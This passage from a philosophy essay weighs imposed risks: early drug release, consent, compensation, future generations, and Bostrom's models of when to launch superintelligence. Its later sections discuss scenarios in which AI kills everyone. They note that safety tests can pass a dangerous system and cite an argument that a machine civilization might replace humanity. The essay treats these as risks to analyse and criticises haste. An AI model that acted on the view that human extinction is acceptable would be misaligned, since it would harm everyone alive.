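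|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARED | 1 | 1 | 1 | Up 9 in 100,000 |
| NARROW | 2 | 1 | 1 | Up 9 in 100,000 |
| WIDE | 101 | 1 | 100 | Up 9 in 100,000 |

Everyone gains the same amount in all three versions, so a fair rotation removes the difference between them. Aggregationists argue similarly that people who lose from one policy will win from others, but Hansson makes this a condition. If the same town is exposed every time, its residents can refuse the next release, even if nearly everyone else in the country has gained overall.

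### How wide is the system?

Hansson calls his principle preliminary, and its main difficulty is deciding what counts as the system. An exposed person in NARROW gains nothing from this treatment, but she has probably benefited from antibiotics and may one day need a drug that the agency approves quickly. If the system is the whole of modern medicine, it works to her advantage, and the agency could use this advantage to justify almost any release.

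Oberdiek makes a similar argument in his book. Amish farmers gain nothing from modern transport, but he argues that they gain from a general permission to impose comparable risks for comparable benefits. Simons finds this promising but worries that it again uses other people's benefits to justify the risk to the farmers. The worry seems justified if the farmers would be just as well off under a rule that permitted ploughs and barn fires but forbade aircraft.

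A better test is whether the exposed person would have better prospects under a rule that permits releases like this one, with the exposures likely to come her way, than under a rule that forbids them. Future treatments that she would get sooner under the permissive rule count, but antibiotics don't, because they would be available under both rules. Asking whether she would lose the other benefits if the agency waited is too strict a test. My neighbour could say of any one of my car journeys that she would still have the benefits of driving if I had stayed at home.

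Hansson's principle also gives no weight to the patients who die waiting, because it concerns only what people may do to others. Read strictly, it would forbid a one-off release that killed ten people and saved ten million. Few defenders of rights would accept this. Smith notes that even Nozick allowed that infringing rights may be permissible to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A release that kills ten people and saves 100 is not on that scale, but the patients still have a strong claim on the agency to try to create a system in which early releases would be fair.

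### Consent as a substitute for benefit

If an exposed person gains nothing from the treatment, her consent is the most obvious thing that may justify exposing her. McCarthy holds that consent can make an otherwise wrong exposure permissible, as when an adult agrees to receive radiation in an experiment. Even when the benefit is large enough to justify a risk without consent, he thinks we should normally ask first, unless asking would be too difficult.

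Requiring everyone's consent to a large project gives each person a veto. If each of the million exposed people is 99.999 percent likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 22,000. A few might refuse just so they could demand a high price. For AI development, everyone alive might have a veto. The requirement would also forbid SHARED if one person refused, leaving everyone else less safe.

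*Hypothetical consent* avoids the veto by asking what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Hansson objects that philosophers have not found a single rule for choosing under uncertainty that everyone under those conditions would accept. Some would maximise the expected benefit, and others guard against the worst outcome. The disagreement matters less here than usual because the worst outcome is death whichever option the agency chooses.

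The bigger problem is deciding what the imaginary people know. If nobody in NARROW knew which group they were in, each would gain an average of 4.5 in 100,000 from the release, so all of them would have reason to agree. But this assumption also leads to the aggregationist's answer in WIDE, so it adds no protection for the exposed people. If people did know their group, the exposed million would refuse, which would give them back their veto.

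Hypothetical consent is also not consent. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm discusses a voter who has read only one candidate's programme and currently prefers that candidate. We may not cast her vote for her on that basis, because she is entitled to decide when she knows enough to choose. An agency that infers consent from people's likely preferences takes the same decision away from them.

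*Collective consent*, such as a vote, at least involves real people. But in WIDE the beneficiaries outnumber the exposed people by a hundred to one, so an ordinary majority vote would let the beneficiaries consent on the exposed people's behalf. A vote among the exposed people alone would mean more, because although some would still be outvoted, it would be by people who share the danger.

### Paying for the risk or for the injury

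Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened. Hayenhjelm argues that such compensation cannot be enough to make an act permissible, because a bully who repeatedly violates someone's rights and pays in full each time has not respected those rights. She quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's objection that compensation then becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". The objection has less force when someone imposes a risk reluctantly, to save lives, after looking for a safer way.

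An agency that intends to pay must choose whether to pay for the risk or for the injury. Endörfer returns to Jeb, the farmer who loses an arm to aircraft debris. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone who is hit, or they could give each of the ten million people under the flight paths 50 cents in advance. Both plans cost $5 million on average, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he already got his 50 cents. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why, since on their view the two plans are equally good for him.

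He is right about Jeb, but the comparison partly reverses when the victim dies. Someone killed in an accident can receive only money that was paid beforehand. If someone spends her $136 on a smoke alarm, she may even reduce her overall risk. An agency that wanted to do right by everyone would have to pay both for the risk, because some victims will die, and for injuries, because others will survive and need care.

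Vaccine-injury schemes follow the second approach. The US National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a scheme that pays people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose funds it, so people who receive the protection share the cost of the injuries. Even someone who never had the vaccine can claim if she caught polio, directly or indirectly, from a person who had received the oral vaccine, which contained live virus. Under such a scheme, the 125 unvaccinated people with polio linked to Cutter's vaccine would have had a strong moral case for payment, although the act names only the oral vaccine.

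For a child with paralysed legs, such a payment can provide treatment, equipment and an income. It doesn't restore the use of her legs, but it makes her life much better. For a death, the act set the payment at $250,000, which goes to the victim's estate. For someone facing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, this is like a free life insurance policy worth $2.50, while avoiding that risk is worth $136 by the health department's figures. The policy is worth having if she has children to support, but it falls far short of making up for the risk.

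### Sharing the risk fairly

The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whose work Endörfer discusses, treats compensation as one part of sharing risks fairly. On her view, whoever imposes a risk must guarantee victims enough compensation that their harm is "reasonably reduced". People can also reject a risky practice if a safer version would bring a similar benefit. So a promise to pay the injured does not excuse an agency that could have prevented the injuries with two more weeks of testing.

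Cai also argues that a guarantee spares everyone the fear of ending up injured and without help. Endörfer replies that people live with tiny risks all the time without much fear, and that a slightly larger payment in advance could make up for any fear they do feel. Endörfer seems right about fear, but the better reason for a guarantee is that an injured person needs far more help than an uninjured one, whether or not she was afraid beforehand.

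When money cannot make up for the possible harm, the agency can still choose more fairly who bears the danger. If it can choose where to begin, it can start among people who could use the treatment, avoid a town that bore the last risk, or pick the place by lottery. A lottery would be fairer than always choosing the poorest town, but it would not turn NARROW into SHARED. Frick's point about forced experiments applies here too. After the draw, the agency would still have to justify the release to the people chosen.

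The agency could offer those people a different protection against death. In NARROW, suppose it pays for a screening programme that lowers each exposed person's risk of dying by 2 in 100,000. The programme would save about 20 of their lives and the release would kill about ten of them, so each person's overall risk would fall by 1 in 100,000. That would satisfy Hansson's requirement that the arrangement work to their advantage, though they could still object that patients gain ten times as much as they do. The agency should start the programme before the release if it can, because people killed by the treatment cannot benefit from anything the agency provides later.

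## Can people who do not yet exist outweigh people who do?

Everyone in the early-release case is alive today, so the agency could at least try to ask for their consent, pay them or offer them screening. It can't do any of this for people who will be born in 200 years. Defenders of rapid progress often appeal to these people because there may be so many of them. If their interests count fully, a small benefit to each could outweigh the deaths of ten people now, or even ten million.

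### Who loses from a delay?

Some people who will benefit from a treatment later are already alive. A healthy woman of 40 who may develop the disease at 45 has the same kind of claim as a patient who is ill now, though hers is weaker if her chance of falling ill is small. Other people, such as a child whose mother is already pregnant, will be born whatever the agency decides. They have a claim too, because the decision can make their lives better or worse. The hard case is a person who would never have existed if the agency had decided differently.

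Most of the harm from a one-year delay falls on people who are already alive. In the early-release case, 100 people die during that year, but a girl born 30 years later will have access to the treatment whichever date the agency chose. The delay harms her only if it also holds back later advances, so that medicine in her lifetime is a year behind where it would have been.

Even then, she may not lose much. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, suggests that bringing human progress forward by five years might have a large total benefit but only a slight one for each person. The benefit to each person may be larger than that. On Gieringer's figures, getting every drug a year late raises each person's yearly risk of death by 2 to 4 in 100,000, which is more than the risk to an exposed person in NARROW. But those figures are for a year's delay to all of medicine, and delaying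 one treatment would rarely have that effect.

### The non-identity problem

A deeper difficulty is that large public decisions affect who is born long afterward, because they change whom people meet and when they have children. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that if a couple had conceived even a split second later, a different sperm would probably have fertilized the egg, and a different child would have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

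A medicine's release date matters less than the invention of railways, but its effects also spread. People who survive because of the medicine take jobs, move house and have children, which affects other people's lives. After enough generations, the population may consist entirely of people who would not have existed if the agency had chosen another date.

Suppose the agency waits, medicine falls a year behind, and a woman called Maya, born a century later, dies of a disease that doctors could otherwise have cured. Without the delay, other people would have been born instead of Maya. So if her life was worth living, she can't say that the delay made her worse off, even though it seems to have harmed her. This is the *non-identity problem*.

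The same reasoning would excuse a reckless agency. If an early release contaminates rivers for centuries, the people who later fall ill may owe their existence to it. In Parfit's best-known example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. Nobody who lives in the depleted world would have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so the policy makes none of them worse off. Yet it seems clearly wrong. The non-identity problem therefore weakens future people's claims equally whether the agency releases too early or too late.

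It arises from the *person-affecting view*, which Parfit summed up as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The most common reply is to reject this view and say that one future can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody who lives in it. If the same number of people will live a century from now whichever date the agency chooses, it is better if fewer of them die young, whoever they are.

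Comparing futures with different numbers of people is harder. On the *total view*, a future is better if the sum of everyone's well-being is greater, so creating an extra happy person is a gain. This leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that a future full of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than one with fewer people and excellent lives. We can avoid this conclusion and still regret Maya's early death, because we don't need the total view to compare two populations of the same size. But an argument that relies on the enormous number of people who might exist does need something like it.

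### Claims that come with a position

Contractualists can't use this reply, because they allow people to object only on their own behalf. Scanlon has suggested that the relevant objections belong to anyone who would be in a certain position, such as living in a badly polluted world. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, describes how Rahul Kumar develops this idea through a comparison with employment. We can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who will get the job. Similarly, an agency could owe something to future patients without knowing who they will be. Finneron-Burns (2016), in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem*, also defends a contractualist solution, in which we owe justification to people who will exist but not to those who merely might have existed.

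Martin replies that the comparison fails. An underpaid employee has the objection that we attribute to employees in general, but Maya lacks the one we attribute to future patients in general, because the delay wasn't bad for her. Martin thinks that when a particular person lacks the reason we assumed someone in her position would have, we should go by the reasons she actually has. The philosopher Corey Katz likewise argues that someone could reasonably accept the act that led to her existence. These are strong objections to the claim that the delay wronged Maya. They are weaker against the more modest idea that an agency should consider whoever will live with the results of its decision, which it can do without knowing who those people will be.

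Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, accepts Kumar's answer but gives future people weaker rights. Floris argues that they matter now as "expected persons", people who are likely enough to exist. Being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does, so Floris ranks it lower. People alive today therefore come first when the stakes are equal, but future people can outweigh them when future people have far more at stake. For example, we may not let severe climate change harm them for trivial benefits to ourselves.

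This ranking, which would favour the exposed people if each side had a life at stake, is doubtful. By the time a future person suffers the harm, she will exist and have as much to lose as anyone. If a company buries a drum of poison that will kill a five-year-old, it is hard to believe that its duty to remove the drum is weaker because she has not yet been conceived.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

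Even if future people have the same kind of claims as we do, those claims may be very weak. Curran (2025) argues this in *Longtermism and aggregation*, setting aside the non-identity problem. She returns to her philanthropist, who can either treat ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk to 100 million people. The research cuts expected deaths from 100 to 50, so it saves 40 more lives in expectation than the treatment.

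Curran argues that four kinds of view still favour the patients. Two of them are ex ante views, which judge by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Helping the patients raises each one's chance of survival from zero to almost one, while helping the citizens raises each one's by 1 in 2,000,000. The first view compares claims one at a time, and any patient's claim is nearly two million times as strong as any citizen's. The second allows partial aggregation, but Curran thinks the citizens' claims are too weak to count, because nobody could permissibly let a stranger die to avoid so small a risk.

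The other two views judge ex post, and they seem more likely to favour the research because they consider the people it would save. But this depends on how the risk is distributed, as Moreno shows in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (2022). Suppose a ship is carrying 1,000 people. Reducing its chance of sinking by 1 in 1,000 saves one life in expectation, and so does reducing each of 1,000 patients' independent risk of death by the same amount. But the first has a 0.1 percent chance of saving anyone, and the second about a 63 percent chance.

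Curran's AI disaster is like the ship, because it kills either everyone in the country or nobody. The philanthropist can be 99.99995 percent sure that the research will save no one. Curran therefore reduces each of the 100 million ex post claims against death to a two-millionth of its full strength. Each is then weaker than a patient's claim, and she argues that they are too weak to be added together. If the citizens' risks were independent, the research would almost certainly save about 50 people, and the ex post views could favour it.

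The citizens in this example are alive, but Curran uses them to represent people in the far future. Such people have weak claims because we can rarely do much to change their prospects, not because they don't exist yet. Some actions are exceptions, such as leaving money in a trust for them.

Moreno reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter view, which holds that the number of people on each side never counts in itself. She suggests that this view favours the near to medium term. More people will live in the next few centuries than are alive today, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping some of them.

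She also considers whether people who reject aggregation could agree in advance to a policy of saving the larger group. Each would then have a better chance of being saved, as long as nobody knew which group they would be in. But people alive today know that they are not in the larger group of future people. The same difficulty affects the idea of taking turns at being exposed, because people in the year 3000 can't run risks for us.

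### Does the argument prove too much?

Curran tests her reasoning on an example unrelated to the far future. A city of ten million people lies below a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can either remove the danger or save one patient, Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but each resident faces only a 0.05 percent risk of death, so contractualism appears to require saving Donald. Most people would want the government to protect the city.

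One of Curran's answers is to judge whole programmes. A government that protects many places from many disasters can expect to save someone eventually, even if each project will probably save nobody. With risks as small as the volcano's, however, it would have to protect about 9,200 cities to be 99 percent sure of saving anyone. Curran points out that this approach would also allow useless projects, because a government could attach them to a programme that is justified as a whole.

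Her other answer is more convincing. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, so over a long enough period we can expect them to save someone. Their chance of saving anyone in a given year is small only because earthquakes are rare. By contrast, we often don't know whether an attempt to influence the far future will work at all. But this distinction also supports some precautions against global catastrophe. If a year of testing would reliably remove a large danger, the people it protects have a strong claim to that testing.

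Another objection is that, in partial aggregation, we could first decide which claims are serious enough to count, treating every possible death as a death, and only then discount them for improbability. The 100 million claims would then count, and they would justify the research. Curran replies with the example of a flight path that saves many passengers time but gives the only inhabitant of an island a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. If we treated that chance as a full claim against death, the passengers' convenience would not count, and we could not allow the route however small the risk.

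This is a good reply to that version, but Francis's method avoids the problem, because it counts both the passengers' convenience and the citizens' claims. Curran's four views therefore don't include every way of limiting aggregation.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend *longtermism*, the view that we should give great moral priority to improving the far future. They make the broader objection that ordinary moral restrictions give way when the stakes are high enough. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, illustrates this with the example of lying to a murderer to save ten people. In Heikkinen's own example, a woman called Lisa can spend a million dollars either on saving one person's life or on treating at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. Someone who rejects aggregation will not agree that the ailments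 add up to stakes high enough to justify letting a person die. This reply is persuasive for minor ailments, but a disaster that may kill 100 million people threatens each of them with a serious loss.

### When the release would harm living people

Curran's philanthropist is choosing whom to help, and neither option would kill anyone who was otherwise safe. An early release would kill people who were otherwise safe. If a dying patient's claim to be saved can outweigh many small benefits to future people, a living person's claim not to be killed should be at least as strong.

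However, an exposed person in the early-release case faces only a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so her ex ante claim is far weaker than a dying patient's. Suppose the release exposes the same million people but helps ten billion future people, improving each one's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000,000. In expectation, it would save 1,000 lives and cause ten deaths. An aggregationist would release the treatment. On the ex ante view, the agency should wait, because each exposed person has 100 times as much at stake as each beneficiary.

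Ex post, whether the release is justified depends on how the benefit comes about. If the 1,000 lives saved come from billions of small independent improvements, the release will almost certainly save about that many people. It may then be justified if the number of people saved can break ties, unless causing a death is at least 100 times as bad as failing to prevent one. If the benefit is instead a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of a breakthrough that saves all ten billion, the agency will almost certainly kill about ten people and save nobody, which would be hard to defend to the victims' families.

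But Curran's islander case also shows that people who reject aggregation can allow some risks to people who do not benefit. If the risk to each living person were small enough, and each future person gained something comparable, the same reasoning could support the release.

The release could also endanger future people. If it left a poison in the soil that gave each of ten billion future people a 1-in-10,000,000 risk of death, it would cause 1,000 expected deaths, although no individual would have a strong ex ante claim against it. Someone who ignores small benefits to future people has to explain why such small risks to them should matter. The best answer is probably that the agency would be causing these deaths, not merely failing to prevent them.

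### A delay of ten million years

The balance between present and future people changes greatly if we count each possible future life in full and add them up. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each life lasts about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars loses more than 10¹³ possible lives. Simulating people on computers would raise that loss to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

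These numbers seem to imply that settlement should happen as fast as possible. Even on the lower estimate, one second of delay means losing over a thousand times as many lives as there are people alive today. A policy that brought settlement forward by a second could then justify killing most of the present population, if the survivors could carry on just as well. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the method rather than to hurry.

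Bostrom himself draws almost the opposite conclusion, because a civilization that destroys itself never settles the stars and so loses its entire future, not just the small part it would lose through delay. He uses the term *existential risk* for an event that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose humanity has a probability *s* of surviving to enjoy a future that lasts *T* years, each equally valuable. A delay of *d* years shortens that future but raises the probability of survival by Δ. The delay is worthwhile if

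(*s* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) > *sT*, or equivalently *d* < Δ*T*/(*s* + Δ)

If *T* is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, a delay of up to 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years is worthwhile. Because *s* + Δ can't exceed 1, the break-even delay is always at least this long. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says that a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion.

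Counting future people therefore usually supports caution when a release could end humanity. It supports speed only when the release adds nothing to that danger, as with most medicines, or when waiting is itself dangerous. For example, a vaccine that might stop a pandemic from wiping us out could reduce existential risk by arriving sooner, so Bostrom's reasoning would favour releasing it.

The ten-million-year figure also depends on humanity lasting a very long time if it survives the present danger. David Thorstad, whom Curran cites, argues that reducing existential risk is worth far less than longtermists suppose. If humanity faced a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, for example, it could expect to last only about 1,000 more years, and a one-point reduction in today's risk would be worth a delay of about ten years. That is one-millionth of Bostrom's figure, but a one-year delay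 would still be justified if it lowered the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

On Finneron-Burns's contractualist view, no one can object to extinction on behalf of people who would never exist, but living people can object strongly on their own behalf. If a release had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, each of us would face 1,000 times the risk that an exposed person faces in the early-release case. The case for caution therefore doesn't depend on counting future people, although counting them can justify a much longer delay.

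### Should we be cautious on other people's behalf?

*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses another argument for caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that when we don't know how much risk other people would accept, we should choose as a very cautious but reasonable person would. In her example, someone has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave some pain in either case, but not severe pain. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She thinks we should also be very cautious with future people, since we don't know what risks they would accept.

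Her theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one,

value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Setting *r*(*p*) equal to *p* gives the ordinary expected value, while setting it to *p*² is more cautious. Suppose humanity's future has a 70 percent chance of being good, worth 10, and a 30 percent chance of being terrible, worth −10. Its expected value is 4, but its value under the cautious formula is −10 + 0.49 × 20 = −0.2. Extinction would have a value of 0, so it ranks above this future under the cautious formula.

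Richard Pettigrew has used an argument like this to cast doubt on setting priorities by such calculations. Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk means assessing each person's prospects by her own attitude and then combining the results. No known way of combining them is acceptable when our choice determines who will exist. If Mogensen is right, respect for future people's caution neither justifies extinction nor gives us a simple argument for delay.

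Bostrom also considers a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, which mainly concerns people who exist now or will exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by an average of perhaps 40 years for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. The trillions of people who might be born later no longer guarantee that safety takes priority over speed. Faster progress might also bring life-extending technology in time for people who would otherwise die of old age, so the risk of a catastrophe has to be weighed against the deaths that occur while we wait for it. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper about AI.

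## How is it argued that faster AI is worth the danger?

Advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, but it might also kill everyone. People who want faster drug approval argue that patients die waiting for treatments, and people who want faster AI development can make the same argument on a far larger scale. They don't need to count benefits to future generations, because the main benefit would be longer lives for people alive today.

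Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether people should speed up or slow down work on *superintelligence*, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, estimated that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was held back.

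In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined a century of scientific progress happening in a decade. His 2026 sequel discusses many ways this could go terribly wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Amodei still treats pushing forward as the only option.

### Risky surgery

The most detailed version of the argument is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.76 percent risk of killing everyone. Counting only deaths among people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. When Bostrom counted all future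 generations in "Astronomical Waste", a reduction of about one in a billion was enough to justify a year's delay.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses a bypass operation will probably die of the disease. The operation may kill her sooner, but if it succeeds she gains years of healthier life. Bostrom sees all of us as in her position, because without a cure for ageing we will all die within decades.

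His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

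(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, a person would have a 3 percent chance of surviving the launch, which would be worth an average of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success leaves people with *L* years to live, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/*L*. Bostrom also considers a future in which AI adds only 20 years, so *L* is 60 and the limit is 33 percent. By the same formula, a 10 percent risk is worth taking if AI adds more than about four and a half years, and a 50 percent risk if it adds more than 40.

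In the model, everyone faces the same danger and gets the same average benefit, as in SHARED. If that were accurate, even an ex ante contractualist, who asks whether the launch is a good bet for each person, could accept a very dangerous launch. In reality, old and young people have different reasons to hurry, and some people may not get the treatments.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Besides launching now or never, developers could delay the launch to give researchers time to make the system safer, although some people would die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore calculates the launch date that gives the people alive today the most expected years of life.

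Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). Rearranging Bostrom's solution gives a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Below that level, the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. The waiting times in the table below are his, and the second column is calculated from the formula.

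| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

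Suppose launching AI today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year. After 9.4 years, the risk is about 19 percent. In the model, 21 percent of people die during the wait, but each person's chance of reaching the long life after launch still rises from 50 to 64 percent.

If safety work reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately and accept the 50 percent risk. If it reduces the risk by 90 percent a year, the best wait is under two years because the work is soon done. The longest waits are at rates in between. The right launch date therefore depends on a rate of progress that nobody has measured, and someone who guesses 1 percent when the true rate is 10 percent would launch nine years too early.

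The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come late in life instead of being spread evenly over those years.

If safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, replacing the 2.5 percent death rate with today's actual rate of 0.76 percent means the launch should wait until the risk is about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The correct wait is slightly shorter, because the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still many times longer than Bostrom's.

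### Distant years and cautious people

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Economists represent this with a *discount rate*. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at present value, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the alternative is never launching, discounting at this rate lowers the highest acceptable risk of launching now from 97 percent to 44 percent.

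Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after a successful launch could be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, the limit rises to 72 percent, even with discounting.

A third adjustment reflects aversion to risk. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them, so they don't value each extra year equally. Bostrom represents this by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a figure from studies of how people value length of life. Doubling those adjusted years then makes a life only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a 50 percent chance of doubling them isn't worth a 50 percent chance of death.

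The next table adds these adjustments one at a time, with safety work cutting the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

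None of these changes leads to a very long delay. But in the last row, where the risk starts at 50 percent, the launch still has about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's cautious decision-maker would accept these odds, which are worse than Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, because people would also die during a longer wait.

Someone who thinks that about 70 years make a full life, and that further years add little, should want a much longer delay. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects it seems attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't help much in deciding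 how much risk a 30-year-old should take to live past 800.

### Moving fast and then pausing

The models so far assume that safety work progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they have the actual system to study and can use it to help with the work. After that, progress should slow again as they run out of easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year before the system exists. Once it exists, the rate jumps to 70 percent a year for about four months, then falls to 25 percent for the following year before returning to 5 percent. Those 16 months cut the risk by almost half, which would take nearly 13 years at the earlier rate.

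If this is right, a pause is most useful just after the system is ready. Suppose the system is five years away, and the risk would be 50 percent if it were launched today. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan in the model is to pause for 1.3 years after it arrives, which leaves a 20 percent risk. If developers could have the system immediately, the best plan is to take it and then pause for the same 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would then come five years sooner, with a 26 percent risk.

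However, the plan assumes a jump in safety progress, and it is much worse if that jump or the pause never happens. Without the pause, the developers would have brought the danger forward without doing the work that was supposed to reduce it. Bostrom says that a leading company could use its lead over its rivals to pause, but that the current lead is only a few months. A pause of four months would reduce the 50 percent risk to about 35 percent.

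Competition may prevent even that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing for a prize that goes to the winner. If *V* is the value of the prize, *I* the investment, π the chance that the system is safe and *D* the damage a catastrophe does to each rival, the two conditions for deploying are:

- for a rival afraid of losing the race: *V* > *I*/π
- for the two rivals together: *V* > (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π

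If an AI requires an investment of 1, has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and would otherwise do damage of 100 to each of two rival developers, a racing developer deploys it once the prize is worth about 1.1. The prize would have to be worth about 23 to justify the danger to both. The racing developer's threshold leaves out the damage, presumably because holding back makes it little safer if its rival launches anyway. Developers who speed up in the hope of pausing later are therefore gambling that their rivals will also be willing to stop.

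Safety tests could help developers decide when to end a pause. In another of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a very dangerous system, but one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would still pass each test 80 percent of the time.

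Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For example, work might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Researchers might also keep improving computer chips and algorithms in the meantime, so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends. He therefore says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### The people and preferences left out

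Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist, and postpones the question of what is best when future generations count too. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown the conclusion when critics object. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they decide to study first, especially if a catastrophe might happen before the later work appears.

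In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he doesn't think only existing people matter, and that he was working out one part of a complicated moral question separately. Philosophers often do this, and it is reasonable when the other parts change the answer only slightly, but here they change it a lot. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

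Some defenders of acceleration give a different reason for focusing on living people. They argue that we can't predict the effects of AI policy over millions of years, and that if AI did kill us, it might build a flourishing civilization. On this view, human extinction would be a disaster for eight billion people but would not leave the future empty. The argument depends on whether the machines would be conscious and have good lives, which nobody knows. Even if they would, a happy machine civilization would not satisfy the many people who want their own children and grandchildren to have a future.

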